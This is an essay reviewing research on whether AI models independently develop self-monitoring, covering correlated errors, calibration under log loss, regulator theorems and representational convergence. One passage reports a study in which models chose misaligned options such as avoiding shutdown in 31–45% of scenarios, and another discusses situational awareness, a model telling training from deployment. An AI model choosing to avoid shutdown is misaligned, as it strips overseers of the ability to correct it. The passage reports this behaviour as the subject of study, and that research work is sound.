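Some models have a nearly literal ancestor. When two teams finetune the same base model, both assistants start with its weights, so anything they have in common may come from that model. Two base models trained from scratch start with different random weights and inherit no trained weights. Their architecture is the closest equivalent to inherited machinery, because it limits what training can build, much as an embryo's development limits what evolution can change. The task, such as predicting the next word or earning a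 reward, corresponds to the environment. Training the network again from new random weights corresponds to replaying evolution.

Text is harder to classify because it is part of the environment, as something the network has to predict, but also contains solutions the network can copy. Suppose a model learns to hedge on obscure questions. If it learned to do so because its own answers to them are often wrong, it developed the solution itself during training. If it copied people who hedge on such questions, the solution came from the text, and a thousand models trained on that text would count as one origin.

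*LLM DNA* (2025) reconstructs a family tree of language models from their behaviour, with a method biologists use for species. Although the method used no release dates, the tree largely matches the known history, including the descent of Llama 3 from Llama 2. But the method will fit a tree to almost any table of distances, and models also acquire much from outside their lineage.

### Four things that models share

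Text is the most obvious thing that trained networks share. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that today's large models cannot have fully independent training data. By convention, researchers call models "independently trained" if they differ in architecture, training objective, optimisation and data selection, even when the data come from the same sources.

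Most language models are also transformers, a design that uses a mechanism called attention to draw on other words when processing each word. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested how much the design matters. They trained a transformer and two rival designs, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order, with six random starts each. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the probabilities that the models gave to words correlated at 0.93 or more, even across designs. Training on the same text was therefore enough to make the models similar in how they predicted ordinary words.

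But these models were small, and simple statistics such as word frequency explain most of the variation in such predictions. Harder skills may depend more on the network's design. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the MLP-Mixer, a network without attention, beat a transformer by an order of magnitude on one artificial task. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares internal representations in four models. By one measure, the three that read text only from left to right resembled each other more than they resembled the fourth, which reads in both directions. A second measure did not distinguish the fourth from the other three.

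Post-training recipes spread through publication. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) took base models that share no weights with Olmo 3 and finetuned them on the 2.15 million example conversations used for Olmo 3. They also followed Olmo 3's approach to DPO. If both families of models declined the same kinds of question, the shared conversations would be the first place to look for the reason.

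Finally, models learn from other models' outputs. The same team used six models, including some from OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA, to write nearly 15 million documents, and trained some of its own base models on them. A trait can therefore pass from one company's model to another's without the companies sharing weights, much as bacteria pick up genes from unrelated bacteria.

### Inheriting the talk without the capacity

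Human writing is full of people describing their doubts, moods and trains of thought. A model can learn to produce such descriptions without having anything to describe. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. Gemini described brainstorming, picturing the savanna, and reading the poem aloud several times to adjust the rhythm, though it had no way to read aloud. They count a self-report as introspective only if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. They concluded that Gemini's account was most likely an imitation of human writers.

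Training data contain so many signs of an inner life that the same signs in a model's output stop being informative, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the gaming problem, after the philosopher Jonathan Birch. The same model can play a character who claims to be conscious or one who denies it. Changes in a model's reports also prove little. Prompts about distressing events raise models' scores on anxiety questionnaires, and relaxation exercises partly lower them again, but a model could produce both effects from what it has read about anxious people.

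Models also seem to have inherited a common description of AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour on nine tests, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. Even when the models were shown the exact test questions, their predictions correlated at only 0.24 with their behaviour. The average of the other models' predictions about *themselves* correlated better with a given model's behaviour, at 0.35. Averaging gives the group an advantage by removing noise, but each single model's predictions also fitted the other models' behaviour almost as well as its own.

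If twelve models describe their thinking in similar terms, the similarity may come from human writers. Models' reports about states that people don't have, and so never describe, are better evidence. Comșa and Shanahan chose sampling temperature for another of their tests partly for this reason.

### How alike are models' mistakes?

A shared wrong answer is better evidence that two models aren't independent than a shared right answer, which they may give just because both match the facts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share wrong answers, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the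 figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the team accounted for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the team knew of no public statement connecting the two models. In biology, a match that close would suggest recent common descent.

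Random choice is too low a baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead used other models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match. They also measured how differently 38 models write, by checking how much better a program compresses two models' responses together than separately. On all ten groups of tests, models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers, after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was modest (−0.22), but it suggests that shared errors depend on the models as well as the questions.

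Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events that had already been decided, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of that correlation comes from how error is measured. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro also compared the models' biases across five subject areas with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT. These biases correlated at 0.87, as expected if the models had absorbed human biases from text, but five areas are too few to be sure. Spiro named shared training text, similar post-training and the transformer architecture as possible causes of the models' similarity, but did not test them against each other.

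A similar dispute concerns open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that more than 70 models give strikingly similar responses to creative prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that any two responses to the same prompt will look somewhat similar. Even among response pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% passed the similarity threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the objection explains much of the similarity but perhaps not all of it.

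### How many cases do twelve models make?

Statisticians have a formula for discounting correlated cases. If *n* measurements all correlate with each other at *r*, their average is only as precise as the average of

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent measurements. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. Mixing companies barely helped, since models from the same family correlated at about 0.44 and models from different families at 0.39. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a wider gap, 0.53 against 0.34, among 21 model configurations that counted as 2.6 votes.

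The result also depends on what one measures. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models supplied only about two effective votes when answers were scored as right or wrong. When the study measured how varied the models' departures from human judgements were, the same panels were worth between 4.2 and 6.5 people.

These figures measure whether models fail on the same questions, so none of them can serve as *r* for self-monitoring. To count origins, we would need to know whether one model tends to have the capacity when another does, across alternative histories of AI development. Nobody can observe those histories, so the values of *r* below are assumptions, chosen to show how much the count depends on *r*. They apply to models that all pass some test of self-monitoring.

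| Assumed *r* | Effective cases from 12 models | Effective cases from 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With *r* at 0.8, twelve models count as 12 / 9.8, or about 1.2 cases, and another 88 models of the same kind would add almost nothing. One model that shared nothing with them would add a whole case. The same discount applies to failures, so if twelve closely related models all lacked a capacity, that would count as little more than one failure to produce it.

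### Contingent on what?

A low effective number of independent origins doesn't show which of the shared ingredients matters. Researchers in AI alignment have proposed that the main question about any trait that looks convergent should be what it is contingent on.

Their example is trees. Tall, woody, long-lived plants evolved many times, in lineages no more closely related to each other than to many plants that aren't trees. But all those lineages are vascular plants, which have tissue for carrying water and sugars. Trees are therefore convergent among vascular plants but contingent on vascular tissue. The answer also depends on how "tree" is defined. If a tree must have growth rings, palms and tree ferns no longer qualify, and the trait is contingent on something that, among living plants, only seed plants have.

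Vascular tissue seems to have evolved just once, over 400 million years ago. As a commenter on the proposal pointed out, a single origin is weak evidence of accident, since the first vascular plants may have crowded out any rivals. The case for accident is much stronger if there is separate evidence that a chance event made the origin possible. Similarly, if one AI company discovered how to make a model monitor itself and every other company copied the method, we would not know whether the others would have found it on their own.

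The proposal also suggests that situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to tell whether it is in training or in use and to reason about its own features, might depend on learning from data that the system's own actions produce. Reinforcement learning supplies such data because the model learns from its own answers. Pretraining on human text does not, although the growing amount of model-written text on the web blurs the distinction. The suggestion is tentative, but an experimenter could test it by training a model without data from its own actions.

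### Replaying a training run

The easiest way to replay training is to change only the seed, the number that determines a network's random starting weights and often the order of its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. Larger networks were more likely to succeed. A developer who trained only one network of a given size could easily have mistaken a chance result for the typical result at that size.

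Baherwani and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia, a family of real language models trained from ten seeds at each of several sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten did at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Ten successes out of ten still leave some doubt that every run would succeed, since a capacity that develops in only 75% of runs would show up in all ten about 6% of the time.

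Larger models do not become alike in every respect. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracked the word predictions of Pythia models that differed only in seed. The predictions grew alike early in training, drifted apart as the models began to use context, and then slowly converged again, except in the smallest models. Predictions of rare words ended up less alike than they had started. A form of self-monitoring that is seldom needed to predict the training data might likewise vary from seed to seed.

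Reruns of this kind estimate P(*C* | *K*), the share of training runs under conditions *K* that end with capacity *C*, but only for a very narrow *K*. All the runs use the same text, architecture and method, much as the *Anolis* lizards shared genes and embryonic development.

Saved checkpoints are the counterpart of the frozen bacteria in Lenski's citrate replays, and they also let researchers move parts of a later network into an earlier one. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint at which a model could do a task and imposed them on the previous checkpoint. This recovered most of the ability, so those patterns were largely what the earlier network had lacked. Checkpoints can also help locate the stage at which a model begins to detect injected concepts.

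The most direct test of contingency is to repeat training without one ingredient. Tice and colleagues did this with text about AI, filtering it out of the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which removed about 9% of the pretraining documents. They then gave both this model and one trained on unfiltered text scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the filtered model 31%. When the team instead kept the text about AI and added documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the data, the rate fell to 9%. The added documents still made a large difference after post-training.

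How these models acted as assistants thus depended partly on what people and other models had written about assistants. The team trained one model per condition, each using about 20,000 hours of high-end chip time, so some of the gap between 45% and 31% could be due to the random seed. The equivalent experiment for self-monitoring would remove people's descriptions of their own thoughts and doubts from the training data, then test whether the model could still tell which of its answers were wrong. Removing them all would be hard, because people express doubt throughout ordinary writing, in phrases like "I think" and "probably".

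## Why might training favour self-monitoring, and why might it not?

There are three arguments that capable systems should come to monitor themselves. The first is based on the penalty for confident mistakes in training. Even a model that had never read an expression of doubt would have to put a probability on every possible next word, and training would still penalise it for being confidently wrong. The other two arguments start from control theory and from the usefulness of self-knowledge. All three concern what training favours, so they could support convergence even where counting closely related models can't.

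### Does log loss produce self-knowledge?

The first argument has three premises:

1. Language models learn to predict text by minimising log loss, a penalty that depends on the probability they gave to the word that actually came next.
2. On average, log loss is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one, so a well-trained model states honest probabilities.
3. A system with honest probabilities knows when it is likely to be right.

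The conclusion is that training on text produces at least one form of self-monitoring, calibrated confidence.

Calculus proves the first half of premise 2. Suppose an event has a true chance *p* and the model predicts it with probability *q*. The penalty is −ln *q* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't, so the average penalty is

*L*(*q*) = −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

The slope of this curve is (*q* − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)), which is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when it is above, so the curve is lowest at *q* = *p*. If the true chance is 0.6, predicting 0.9 gives an average loss of 0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 2.303, or about 0.98, compared with about 0.67 for predicting 0.6.

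Penalties that are lowest on average when the model predicts the true probability, such as log loss, are called proper losses. If the penalty were instead the distance between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0), training would favour false certainty. For an event with a true probability of 0.6, predicting 0.6 would give an average penalty of 0.48, while predicting 1 would give only 0.40.

The second half of premise 2 is less secure, because real networks never reach the lowest possible loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a weaker condition that still ensures a network is close to calibrated. A network is close to calibrated if and only if its loss can't be lowered much by adjusting its finished predictions with a function that changes only gradually (a Lipschitz function). For example, a network that predicts 0.9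 for events with a true chance of 0.6 fails the condition, because changing those predictions to 0.6 would lower the log loss by about 0.31 nats per event. Błasiok and colleagues think it plausible that well-trained deep networks meet the condition. But the result applies only to the data and loss used in training, so it doesn't guarantee that a model stays calibrated after post-training with other rewards.

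Calibration by itself is also a modest achievement. A model that gets half of its answers right could give every answer a 50% chance of being correct and be perfectly calibrated, but those estimates wouldn't help it choose which questions to decline. Log loss does favour distinguishing between questions. Always predicting 50% gives an average loss of 0.69 per question. If the model can separate the questions it has an 80% chance of getting right from those where its chance is 20%, and predicts accordingly, the average loss falls to 0.50.

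Premise 3 is the weakest, because pretraining probabilities are about what somebody else wrote. After "My favourite colour is", even a perfect predictor would spread its probability over many words, because people have different favourites. After "The chemical symbol for gold is", nearly all writers continue the same way, so a spread would reflect gaps in what the model has learned. And where most writers repeat a misconception, an accurate prediction gives the misconception a high probability.

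A language model's probability for the next word indicates how likely its own answer is to be correct only if the question has one correct answer with one usual wording, most writers get it right, and the model answers with the word it gives the highest probability. Multiple-choice questions come close to meeting these conditions. Even then, self-monitoring requires the model to use the probability, for instance by declining to answer when it is low. A forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance can easily infer that the forecast "rain" has a 60% chance of being right, but log loss on other people's text doesn't directly reward a model for making that kind of inference or acting on it.

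### Does good control require a model of oneself?

The argument from control theory is more ambitious. Its premise is that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system. A capable agent has to control itself as well as its surroundings, so it must contain a model of itself.

The first premise goes back to a theorem that Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved about regulators such as thermostats. The state of a system, *S*, and the regulator's action, *R*, together determine an outcome, *Z*. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of *Z*, a measure of how varied the outcomes are, as low as possible. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its actions by a mapping

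*h*: *S* → *R*,

which assigns one action to each state of the system.

To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, with different outcomes. It could then make the outcomes less varied by more often taking the action that leads to the more common outcome, so it is not optimal. So all the actions an optimal regulator might take in a given state lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one action for each state therefore leaves the outcomes unchanged and gives the mapping *h*.

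This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A heating system that tosses a coin to choose between two equally good boilers can be optimal, but the state of the room doesn't determine its action. Conant and Ashby acknowledged such regulators and called them "unnecessarily complex". The mapping from states to actions can also be too simple to count as a model, since it may assign the same action to every state.

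Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that covers all good regulators. They start from a set of acceptable combined states of agent and environment that lead only to one another. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can take the matching environment states to be what the agent "believes" possible. They showed that these beliefs change consistently as the agent receives new information. However, the beliefs may be trivial, since even a doorstop counts as a good regulator, with a single belief that never changes.

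Their theorem also bears on the second premise, because it covers an organism that regulates its own body temperature. Even in that case, the organism's model is of its environment, so by this theorem, regulating oneself does not require a model of oneself.

One could instead apply the older theorem inside the agent, treating one part of the network as the regulator and another as the system it regulates. The simplest optimal regulator would then choose its actions according to the state of the other part, which is close to the definition of self-monitoring. But this assumes that one part of the network already regulates another, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

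A newer theorem has a much more substantial notion of a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each made up of a series of steps. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and every state is reachable from every other. *P* is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a certain next state. If the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for goals of up to *n* steps, then anyone who can query the agent can work out an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

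√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501 steps.

The method is to offer the agent a choice of bets. For example, the agent must press a worn button 50 times, and the button only sometimes turns on a light. The agent's first action commits it to aiming for the light to come on either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome. If it switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" when *k* reaches about 30, the button must work about 60% of the time. The agent's choices therefore reveal how often the button works, whatever the agent's architecture or training.

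*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. But Richens and colleagues proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned anything about *P*. This exception may matter for language models, because a base model predicts one word at a time and it isn't obvious that it pursues goals that take many steps.

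More importantly, *P* describes how the environment responds to an action. Richens and colleagues give the example of a robot that can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. Choosing well seems to require self-knowledge, since the robot should fetch the engineer if it would probably fail at the repair. If its gripper tends to slip, the slips will show up in *P*, so its world model will include a fact about its own body. But it may also tend to plan badly, which is not part of *P*. The formula includes the agent's failure rate δ, but the proof doesn't require the agent to know δ.

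The theorem therefore implies that a world model is nearly unavoidable for agents with long-term goals, but it does not settle whether that model includes the agent itself. It might be easy for an agent with a good world model to add itself as another object, but the theorem does not require this extra step.

### Will training select whatever is useful?

Perhaps self-monitoring is so useful that training will favour it even if it isn't necessary. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) argue in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that the indicators various theories associate with consciousness overlap closely with the features a system needs for general intelligence, so more capable systems will tend to have more of them. These theories include attention schema theory, on which the brain models its own attention. They describe this part of their report as speculative and highly contested.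 Extending this argument to self-monitoring requires assuming that self-monitoring improves performance and that training finds whatever improves performance.

Research on robots provides some support for the first premise. A robot with a model of its own body can try out movements internally before it makes them. Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, compared this with learning the movements directly. The advantage of self-modelling grew with the number of independent ways a robot could move (*R*² = 0.90). *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) proposes that learning to model itself also helps an agent in groups, by making it better at modelling others and easier for them to predict. But a base model has no limbs to coordinate and no partners during training, so neither benefit clearly applies to it.

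How much a language model benefits from self-monitoring depends on how developers score its answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and declining earns nothing. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns it *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average, so it should decline whenever *p* is below *c* / (1 + *c*). If a wrong answer loses one point, this threshold is 50%. If a wrong answer loses nothing, the threshold is zero, and a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that monitors itself.

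A direct test counted against the second premise. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, trained small simulated animals to find food and avoid predators, and gave some of them three extra modules. One estimated the animal's confidence and surprise, another predicted its future internal states, and the third tracked a sense of elapsed time. The animals could use the modules' outputs but didn't have to. Across 20 random seeds, the modules brought no significant benefit. The confidence estimate hardly varied, and changing it by hand had almost no effect on what the animal did. Xie explains that the modules only repackaged information the animals already had, so it was easier for them to learn to ignore the modules.

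Xie then rewired the agents so that their decisions had to depend on the modules. In a harder environment, with changeable predators and some poisonous food, these agents ate 1.08 items of food per death, compared with 0.90 for agents with optional modules. But agents with no self-monitoring scored 1.03, and slightly larger agents without the modules scored 1.18. The rewired agents' score did not differ significantly from any of the others. The agents had fewer than 40,000 parameters and lived in a simple world, so they may have had little to gain from monitoring themselves. Still, the results show that agents given self-monitoring modules don't necessarily learn to use them.

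Artificial evolution has been more favourable to self-monitoring. It keeps and varies the networks that perform best, so it needs no target value for each internal state. Yamato, Suzuki and Arita (2022) used it to obtain networks that monitor their own memory, an ability called metamemory. Selection can therefore produce a form of self-monitoring, at least on a task chosen to study it. The result doesn't show how often selection would do so on tasks chosen for other reasons.

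### What ordinary training leaves out

The main argument against convergence is that ordinary training never shows a model its internal states. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) illustrates this with models whose layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. The training text never states, for example, which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat", so nothing directly rewards a model for reporting it. When Geiping trained models on such answers, they learned to report many of their internal states, so the obstacle was at least partly the missing training signal rather than a basic inability.

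This argument is strong against self-reports but weaker against other kinds of self-monitoring. Training adjusts every layer of the network to reduce the loss, so a later layer can come to depend on any property of an earlier layer that helps with prediction, even if the model never learns to describe that property. A reward for well-judged refusals would also provide an indirect training signal for self-monitoring. Hampton's monkeys learned from food rewards which tests to decline, though nobody told them how strong their memories were.

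Self-monitoring could also arise as a by-product of training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models do. The paper attributes this to the model's access to the abstractions it has learned, and finds no proof in these results that the model is aware of its own processing. A model already has access to its own abstractions, so training wouldn't have to reward that access separately.

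Surface cues may also weaken the incentive to self-monitor, because they may provide most of the same benefit and be easier to learn. The model described earlier, which separates questions with an 80% chance of success from questions with a 20% chance, might do this by topic alone, giving low confidence to anything obscure. This would reduce its loss from 0.69 to 0.50. If an internal signal could then split the 80% group into questions with a 95% chance and questions with a 65% chance, the loss on that group would fall from 0.50 to 0.42. Training therefore still favours the internal signal, but there is less left to gain from it once the model has learned the surface cue.

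Geiping had to discourage models from guessing from context even when training them directly on their internal states. Geiping kept a running table of the most common answer for each word and type of question, and gave examples whose answers matched the table a tenth of the usual weight. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that models had no consistent advantage in explaining their own behaviour. A stronger Qwen model explained a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did, although one other pair of models did show a self-explanation advantage on one task. General ability seemed to matter at least as much as being the model whose behaviour was being explained.

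The self-reports that a model learns from human text reflect how sure the writers were, not how much the model knows. Someone describing the street they grew up on writes with complete confidence, and a model that predicts the text well will reproduce that confidence without knowing the street. Post-training can correct this only if developers reward self-reports that match the model's accuracy.

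### Adding self-prediction by hand

Researchers can also supply the missing signal from the start. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, classify small photographs or judge whether film reviews were positive. Some of the networks also had to predict the activations in one or more of their own layers. The total loss was

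*w*_c × (classification loss) + *w*_s × (average squared error of the self-prediction),

where the weights *w*_c and *w*_s set the importance of each task.

A network can reduce the second term by predicting its activations better or by making them easier to predict. The networks apparently made them somewhat easier to predict. Those with the extra task ended up simpler, with a narrower spread of weights in the final layer and a lower estimate of how many parameters the network effectively uses. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, though it rose a little on the film reviews. Two of the smallest digit networks largely failed to learn their main task when *w*_s was very high.

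The study appeared in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in 2026. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) credits it with establishing self-prediction as a meaningful training objective, and proposes that networks learn about themselves by intervening on their own internal organisation. Premakumar and colleagues had suggested that self-modelling makes a network easier for others to model. Geiping tested a version of this on language models by training simple classifiers to read information from the models' activations. The classifiers did about equally well before and after the models learned to report their internal states.

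In all these experiments, the researchers had to add the self-directed task. Ordinary training corresponds to *w*_s = 0, where the loss doesn't depend on whether a network can predict its own activations. Premakumar and colleagues didn't test whether their ordinary networks had developed some self-prediction, so the results don't rule out that it can arise without the added task. But the small effect on accuracy gives little reason to expect networks to develop it because it helps with the main task.

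### Scoring the arguments

An outcome is inevitable only if it solves a pervasive problem, the problem has few workable solutions, and those solutions can be reached from many starting points. The three arguments meet these conditions unevenly.

| Argument | Pervasive problem? | Few solutions? | Reachable from many starting points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Yes, wherever a network learns to predict text | No, since surface cues often suffice | Plausibly for honest probabilities, but not shown for acting on them |
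| Control theory | Yes for agents with long-term goals | Yes for a model of the world, but not for a model of the self | Not addressed, since the theorems describe agents that are already competent |
| Usefulness | Only where mistakes are costly or bodies are complex | No, since Xie's larger agents did as well without monitoring | Mixed, since evolution produced metamemory but Xie's agents ignored their modules |

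Of the premises, "few solutions" fails most often, because a model can use general knowledge in place of self-knowledge. This works less well when questions look equally hard from the outside but the model knows the answers to only some of them. Surface cues would then no longer lower the loss, but a signal from inside the model still would. The case for convergence is therefore strongest for calibrated confidence on such questions, and weakest for reporting internal states that affect neither the next word nor the reward.

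## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same representations?

Log loss puts similar pressure on many networks, but that doesn't establish what they learn. To find out, researchers compare the activations of trained networks. A network's *representation* of an input is the activations it computes for that input, treated as one long list of numbers. If separately trained networks consistently develop the same representations of the world, perhaps they also develop similar representations of themselves.

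### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The current debate began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. A photograph of an apple and the words "a red apple" are like two shadows of the same apple. A vision model learns from photographs and a language model from words, but each improves by modeling more of the world that produced its data, so their representations should become more similar.

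Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect this:

1. Fewer representations can serve a hundred tasks than ten, so training on more tasks and data leaves fewer options.
2. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it.
3. Networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly, which stops them from using their extra capacity in idiosyncratic ways.

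The argument about tasks is another form of the biologists' premise that few solutions work. It also fits the results of Jiang and colleagues, whose simulated organs relied on more similar gene activity the more traits they had. *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence* supports the argument with a controlled experiment, in which networks that learned a single task developed very different internal geometries, while networks that learned different combinations of tasks became increasingly similar.

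Huh and colleagues also proved that convergence occurs in an idealised world, for networks that learn which observations tend to occur together. Such a network makes the similarity of two observations *a* and *b* equal, up to a constant, to

log [*P*(*a* | *b*) / *P*(*a*)],

which measures how much more often *a* occurs near *b* than it does in general. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, this quantity is the same for pictures as for words, and the two networks end up with the same similarities.

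Real pictures and words don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues concede that language may not capture the experience of a solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech". When they gave language models more detailed captions, the models' representations matched those of vision models better, which suggests that missing information partly limits agreement. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but objects on philosophical grounds that a statistical model of reality is not itself a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it.

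### Two measures of agreement

To compare two networks' representations, researchers compare how inputs relate to one another within each network. They can't match the activations one to one, because the networks may have different numbers of them, in no common order.

One measure is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each input, a researcher finds the *k* other inputs with the closest representations in each network, and works out what share of these neighbours the two networks have in common. Suppose that network A groups things by kind, that network B groups them by where people find them, and that *k* is 2:

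| Input | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, sofa | 1 |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, sofa | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | pine tree, dog | 1 |
| Sofa | pine tree, cat | cat, dog | 1 |
| Pine tree | sofa, wolf | wolf, dog | 1 |

The networks share one neighbour out of two for every input, so the overlap is 0.5. Two unrelated networks would also have an overlap of 0.5 on average, because with *n* inputs the expected overlap is *k* / (*n* − 1), which here is 2/4.

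Huh and colleagues compared ten nearest neighbours among about a thousand captioned images, so the overlap expected by chance was about 0.01. The overlap between language and vision models rose with the language models' ability, but reached only 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with most of the differences still to explain.

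The other main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes in the similarities between all the inputs at once. For each network, a researcher makes a table *K* of the similarity between every pair of inputs and centres it by subtracting the row and column averages. Then

CKA = ⟨*K*_A, *K*_B⟩ / (‖*K*_A‖ ‖*K*_B‖).

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products. The denominator adjusts for the size of the entries, so that identical tables score 1. CKA works much like a correlation between the tables, and it responds to differences that neighbour overlap does not measure. If network B stretched all the large distances but kept every distance in the same order, each input would keep its neighbours, but CKA would fall.

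### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Wider networks get higher CKA similarity scores by chance. Researchers commonly compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more opportunities to score high by chance.

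To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and recalculated the best score over all pairs of layers. They repeated this many times and took a high value from the shuffled results as the new zero:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

with any negative result set to zero. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the ability of the language model, and afterwards 0.45. For neighbour overlap the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, on which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

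Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the calibration itself may have removed the trend in CKA. For unrelated networks, the average CKA is

√(*d*_A *d*_B) / (*n* − 1),

where *d* is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary. With 1,024 inputs, this gives 0.05 for two layers with 50 such directions each, but 0.29 for two layers with 300. The threshold tends to follow whichever pair of layers has the highest chance level, even if another pair has the best real match. If that chance level rises quickly with model size, calibration can erase or reverse genuine growth in similarity.

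The effect differed between families of language models. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the rank correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, but in Pythia it changed only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layer in advance, calibration didn't reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. Two of these families had only three sizes each, which is too few to establish a trend. Still, the results leave global convergence an open question.

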